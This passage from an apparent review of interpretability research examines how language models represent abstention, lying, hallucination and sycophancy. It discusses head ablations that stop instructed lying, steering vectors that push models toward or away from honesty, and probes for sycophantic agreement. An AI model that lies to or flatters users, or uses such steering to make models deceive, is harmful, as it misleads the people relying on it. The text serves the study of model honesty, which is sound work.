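The shared words alone could produce nearly the whole value in Gemma. Real word vectors are not orthogonal, so 0.11 is only a rough baseline, but using the same lists in every model would also help explain why the values are consistent across models. Removing the shared words and measuring the angle again would test this. In the paper, the cosine did not predict whether steering would work.

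Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the control direction raised abstention from 13% to 60% on 30 questions with plausible but false details, and the model wrongly declined only one of 55 real questions. It is unclear whether the rotation was necessary, because in an earlier trial the model abstained on 17 of 20 questions about invented entities with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

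### Comparing different models

Galeone and colleagues describe their results as a double dissociation across models. Gemma detects invented entities but usually answers anyway. Llama-3.2-1B declines every question about them, even though its detection direction, like Gemma's, is nearly orthogonal to its control direction. They infer that detecting an invented entity and acting on that detection are separate faculties.

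This is not a double dissociation in the sense used so far, because it does not compare interventions. It also lacks the second half of the pattern, a model that acts correctly without detecting anything. Llama answers questions about real entities and declines questions about invented ones, so it must distinguish them. As the paper acknowledges, some signal must reach the output by a route the measured direction does not capture.

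The inference also depends on what neuropsychologists call the universality assumption, which is that everyone's mind has the same basic organisation before any damage. Otherwise, a contrast between two patients with different injuries could reflect an earlier difference between them rather than two separable parts of one system. The assumption is reasonable for people, who share a species and much of their development, though it is open to question for skills such as reading.

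It is much less reasonable for language models from different companies. Gemma and Llama differ in size, training data, vocabulary and how their developers trained them to decline. If both had a familiarity detector connected to a step for declining, but training had made the connection stronger in Llama, both would detect unfamiliar input but only Llama would decline. The contrast would then come from the strength of that one connection.

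*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives direct evidence that models differ in this respect. It compared three models that answered 30% to 32% of its questions correctly. Of the questions about events after the cutoff date that the models did not answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% and Qwen3-1.7B about a third. The paper suggests that Qwen attempts an answer by default and declines only when something triggers abstention. It contrasts this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2, in which abstention is supposedly the default and recognising an entity suppresses it.

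The contrast is less certain for Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues found that removing the unknown-entity direction reduced abstention, which is expected if that signal triggers abstention. Strengthening the known-entity feature, which should reduce abstention if Gemma abstains by default, had only a small effect. Gemma also often invents facts about Norlandia and similar places, which fits a tendency to answer by default. If the models have different defaults, the same intervention could remove a signal that triggers abstention in one model and a signal that suppresses it in another, and pooling their results would be misleading.

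Researchers can avoid the universality assumption by applying both interventions to the same model. One would have to stop the model from distinguishing real entities from invented ones, but leave it able to decline when told to. The other would have to stop it from declining, but leave it able to use the distinction in a task such as sorting names into real and invented. Repeating the experiment in other models would show whether they are organised the same way.

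## Honesty: lying, error and sycophancy

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying, mistaken, or agreeing with a mistaken user. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so researchers cannot measure dishonesty just by counting false sentences.

When a model agrees with a user's mistake, the failure can resemble either a lie or a hallucination. The model may contain the information that Australia's capital is Canberra and still agree with the user's wrong answer, or it may lack that information and accept the answer as correct.

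Researchers therefore need to establish what the model knows before a user puts pressure on it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, first asked each question neutrally. They counted an answer as known if the model gave it in at least 80% of 50 samples and assigned it at least 2.7 times the probability of the next-best answer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked questions with and without a user's opinion and looked for answers that changed. A changed answer alone is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model that was guessing would also change its answer easily.

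### Lying and hallucination

Huan and colleagues put the same factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without an instruction to lie. They ablated attention heads on questions where the probability of a false answer was below 0.1 without the instruction and above 0.9 with it. They searched for the head whose removal reduced lying most, then for the best second head to remove along with it, and so on. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the level of hallucination.

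The ablation dissociates lying from recall. The lying score falls only when the model gives the right answer, so the ablated model must still be able to recall the facts. General damage to the model therefore cannot easily explain this result.

Removing the 12 heads does not yet dissociate lying from hallucination. The model rarely hallucinated on these questions, so even if the heads also promoted hallucination, removing them could hardly have lowered the rate. Showing a dissociation would require ablating the same heads while the model answers harder questions honestly. If it gave as many false answers as it does with the heads intact, that would be one half of a double dissociation.

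The other half of the double dissociation requires an intervention that reduces hallucination and leaves lying intact. One candidate is to make the model abstain when it does not know the answer, for example by moderately amplifying the unknown-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues found. Erasing the model's knowledge would not work, because it would increase hallucination and leave the model with no known truth to contradict.

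Suppose the model gave false answers to 60% of obscure questions and, when told to lie, did so on 95% of familiar ones. The results would form a crossover if ablating the heads reduced lying to 8% but false answers only to 58%, while the abstention intervention reduced false answers to 20% but lying only to 93%.

Lying may also be harder than answering honestly. To answer honestly when asked for Australia's capital, the model must retrieve "Canberra". To lie, it must also register the instruction, hold back "Canberra" and find a plausible alternative. Huan and colleagues traced some of these extra steps to the formatting tokens between the question and the response. At these tokens, the model takes in the subject of the question around layer 10 and words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. Zeroing the feedforward modules at these tokens across five consecutive early or middle layers often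 made the model tell the truth. It had little effect when the prompt already asked for the truth.

The model might use these steps to follow any instruction to avoid the obvious answer. A researcher could test this by asking for an Australian city that is not the capital, so that "Sydney" is an honest answer. If the model also answered "Canberra" to this question without the 12 heads, the heads would support a more general ability to follow instructions. The test should use new questions, because the search compared more than 12,000 sets of heads.

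Steering gives some evidence that more than instruction-following is involved. Huan and colleagues derived a direction from 200 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt asked for a lie and the other for the truth, and steered along it at layers 10 to 15. Steering toward honesty raised the share of honest answers to prompts that asked for lies from 20% to 60%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The same direction also made a simulated sales agent more honest, and this agent had an incentive to mislead but no explicit instruction to lie.

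Accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.3% to 59.7% with full-strength steering towards honesty, and to 57.1% with half-strength steering towards lying. The second drop is small for a vector that promotes lying, so at half strength the vector evidently does not make the model lie much unless the prompt gives it a reason to.

The paper also reports that hallucinations produce activations closer to those of true answers than lies do. But the true answers and hallucinations both came from prompts that asked for the truth, while the lies came from prompts that asked for lies. The distances may therefore reflect the prompts more than the answers.

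### Agreeing with right and wrong users

Sycophancy is flattery of a user or excessive agreement with them. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and praise of the user. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means direction from activations at the end of the response.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then became moderate again from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both, with cosines below 0.2.

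The effects of steering were mostly selective. Each cell below gives the change in the target behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
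| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

A single tendency to agree could produce this selectivity between the two kinds of agreement through floor and ceiling effects. Before steering, the model agreed with almost no false claims and with every true one, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A vector that made the model agree with everything would raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at its maximum. A vector that made it disagree with everything would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero.

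A harder test, based on common misconceptions, had more room for change. These are the rates for Qwen3-30B on 2,451 prompts:

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Each kind of agreement is higher after steering towards it than after steering towards the other, a crossover that a single tendency to agree cannot produce. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the 2.8-point difference in genuine agreement is well beyond chance, but the 2.0-point difference in sycophantic agreement is not, because its standard error is about 1.4 points. A paired test might settle whether the second difference is due to chance. Vennemeyer and colleagues also did not check in this test whether the model knew the answers, so some of the "sycophantic" agreement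 may be ignorance.

Even a firm crossover would not require a separate mechanism for each kind of agreement. Suppose the activation records two things about a response along orthogonal unit vectors. It contains +pa if the response agrees with the user and −pa if it disagrees, and +qt if the response is true and −qt if it is false. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference-of-means directions are proportional to

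sycophantic agreement: pa − qt

genuine agreement: pa + qt

and the cosine between them is (p² − q²)/(p² + q²). This is 0.99 when the truth signal q is about 7% as strong as the agreement signal p, and 0.07 when it is about 93% as strong. The published divergence could therefore mean only that the model starts to represent whether the response is true.

The same two signals could explain the selective steering. Adding pa − qt pushes the model towards both agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favour agreeing when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement may hardly change.

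The evidence that praise is separate is stronger, because its direction differs at every depth. However, the researchers had inserted the praise into the responses and measured the effect of steering by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are". The direction might therefore partly encode flattering vocabulary.

### Testing both sides of a claim

Sycophantic agreement began near zero in the main steering experiment, so the experiment could only increase it, whereas developers usually want to reduce it. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tried to reduce it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by adding a steering vector at layer 8. The vector was the average activation before disagreeing minus the average before agreeing. Each topic appeared with two opposite user statements, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round".

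A vector that just makes the model disagree more can seem to remove sycophancy and nothing else. The model may agree less often that cats are better than dogs, while its response to the claim that the Earth is flat barely changes because it already rejects that claim. Testing the opposite statements reveals the problem, because agreement that the Earth is round starts high and can fall.

The second statement also helps identify sycophancy in matters of opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books to movies, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. It therefore had a stable preference for books, though the first result alone would have looked like sycophancy.

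Steering reduced agreement with true statements by 20%, so the vector did not target sycophancy specifically. But it did not reduce all agreement equally. Where the model had agreed with both sides of a topic, agreement fell by 88.9% from an average of 93.2%, while agreement with true statements fell by 14.3% from 95.7%. The difference between the two groups was 74.6 points, compared with 7.3 points for a random direction.

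Buchan concludes that the vector represents general disagreement, and that some kinds of agreement are more susceptible to it than others. This difference could be a resource artefact caused by unequal margins. If the model agrees with a statement in all 20 trials, its true probability of agreeing could be 86% or almost 100%. Well-known facts may therefore be much further from the threshold than preferences for cats or dogs, even though the average rates are similar.

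The off-target effect also depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, the model was instructed to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, it agreed with only 5% of the opinions it had previously endorsed on both sides, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Yet steering at half the original strength reduced its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. With the casual prompt, the same strength reduced this agreement by only 3%.

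The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied fairly distinct subspaces, and the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently but the vector cannot separate them. The separation could instead reflect a difference in topic, because most of the sycophantic items concerned preferences, such as tea or coffee, while the factual items concerned established facts. Comparing true and false claims about the same subjects would be a better test.

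These results are compatible with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, because Buchan's vector contrasted agreement in general with disagreement and acted at an early layer, where the directions for the two kinds of agreement are still similar. One could subtract the sycophantic-agreement direction at a middle layer and repeat the dual-stance test.

### Giving in on facts and on opinions

Sycophantic agreement may have several forms. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In the study's conversations, a user made a claim, the assistant corrected or questioned it, and the user objected with a phrase such as "No, that's not true." The model under study then wrote the next response.

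The researchers learned directions by training probes to recognise sycophantic responses and by computing steering vectors from the difference of means. The table shows how well each method transferred between facts and opinions. Probe results are given as AUROC, and steering results as the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Facts, own direction | Facts, opinion direction | Opinions, own direction | Opinions, fact direction |
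|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, probe | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B, steering | 68 | 64 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steering | 22 | 11 | 59 | 19 |

In Llama, each steering vector had the larger effect on its own kind of sycophancy, a crossover pattern. In Gemma, the vectors were nearly interchangeable, and their cosine similarity was 0.84, compared with −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds similarly and Llama represents them more separately.

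The probe results are less informative than the steering results because the probes may have learned little more than stock apologies. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama.

The experiment also did not establish that the models knew the facts. GPT-5-mini had written the assistant's first correction, so a model that gave in may have been abandoning a statement it could not judge. Repeating the experiment with facts that each model has been shown to know would test whether models still give in when they know the correct answer.

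Steering Llama with separate vectors for facts and opinions reduced sycophancy to as low as 9% and 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for a combined vector. Separate vectors could be useful in practice, but this result is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because adjusting two strengths instead of one gives more settings from which to pick the best.

### Is there one variable behind honesty?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the best evidence for a common variable. In one pair of prompts, a user stated a wrong or a right answer and asked whether it was correct. The second pair asked the model whether a statement was true or false. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed within each pair. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, and across 12 models they shared 40% to 87% of their top heads.

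The connections between heads also matched. Pandey measured how much each connection contributed to each task, and the contributions correlated at 0.993 between tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Correlations were similarly high for prompts that told the model to lie, and in Phi-4, a model from another company.

But these comparisons do not isolate dishonest responses, because in every task one prompt in the pair contained a false answer and the other did not. The shared heads may therefore recognise falsehood, however the model responds to it. The evidence is also weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where only 6 of the top 15 heads for instructed lying were among the top 15 for sycophancy, compared with 5 for a factual task that required no judgement of correctness.

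Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on factual judgements barely moved, from 69% to 70%. If both tasks depended on these heads, both should have changed. The ablation therefore dissociates the two tasks, despite their overlap in the head rankings, unless backup heads compensated for the zeroed ones on factual judgements.

The effect on sycophancy also varied across models. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points instead of raising it. Factual accuracy stayed at 50%, but that is chance level on true-or-false questions, so it could hardly have fallen. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

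Sparse-autoencoder features for sycophancy and false statements partly overlap. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, 41 of the 100 features that best distinguished the sycophancy prompts were also among the top 100 for false statements. However, 24 of the sycophancy features and 32 of the false-statement features were shared with a task about the sentiment of film reviews. Much of the overlap may therefore come from evaluating text in general, so it is unclear whether the shared features represent deception.

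Ying and colleagues provide the main evidence that honesty involves several variables. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies (AUROC of about 0.55). Probes trained on four of these kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version without chat training, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Chat training may therefore have moved the representations of sycophantic lies and the other kinds of truth further apart.

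A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, but this does not show that the model has one general variable for honesty. The probe may combine separate directions for factual falsehoods and sycophantic lies, just as averaging can combine separate refusal directions, even if no later layer of the model combines them. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

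They also steered Llama-3.1-8B and measured its preference for correct answers over wrong ones as a difference in log-probability. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while a general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts change the ratio of the probabilities by only about 5% and 7%, so they are weak evidence about which directions the model uses.

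Pandey obtained much better transfer than Ying and colleagues. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts identified false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a smaller one. Pandey suggests that probes trained on the whole activation transfer badly because they pick up details of a particular task. However, the probes that transferred well were also trained on the whole activation.

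A more likely explanation is that the probes learned different things. Pandey's probes learned whether the user was wrong, while those of Ying and colleagues learned whether the model had given in. A model could use one signal to recognise false statements in many settings and still have separate processes that determine whether it repeats them. This account fits Pandey's finding that training Mistral-7B to resist mistaken users cut sycophancy from 28% to 2%, while the probe recognised false statements almost as well as before (0.836, down from 0.844).

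If this account is right, the label will matter more than the choice of model or probe. To test this, a researcher could use one set of conversations to train two probes, one on whether the user was wrong and the other on whether the model gave in. The researcher could then test both probes on instructed lies about the same topics and on honest statements that use the same words. The last step would be to steer the model along each probe's direction and measure separately whether it can still identify the false claim and whether it repeats it.
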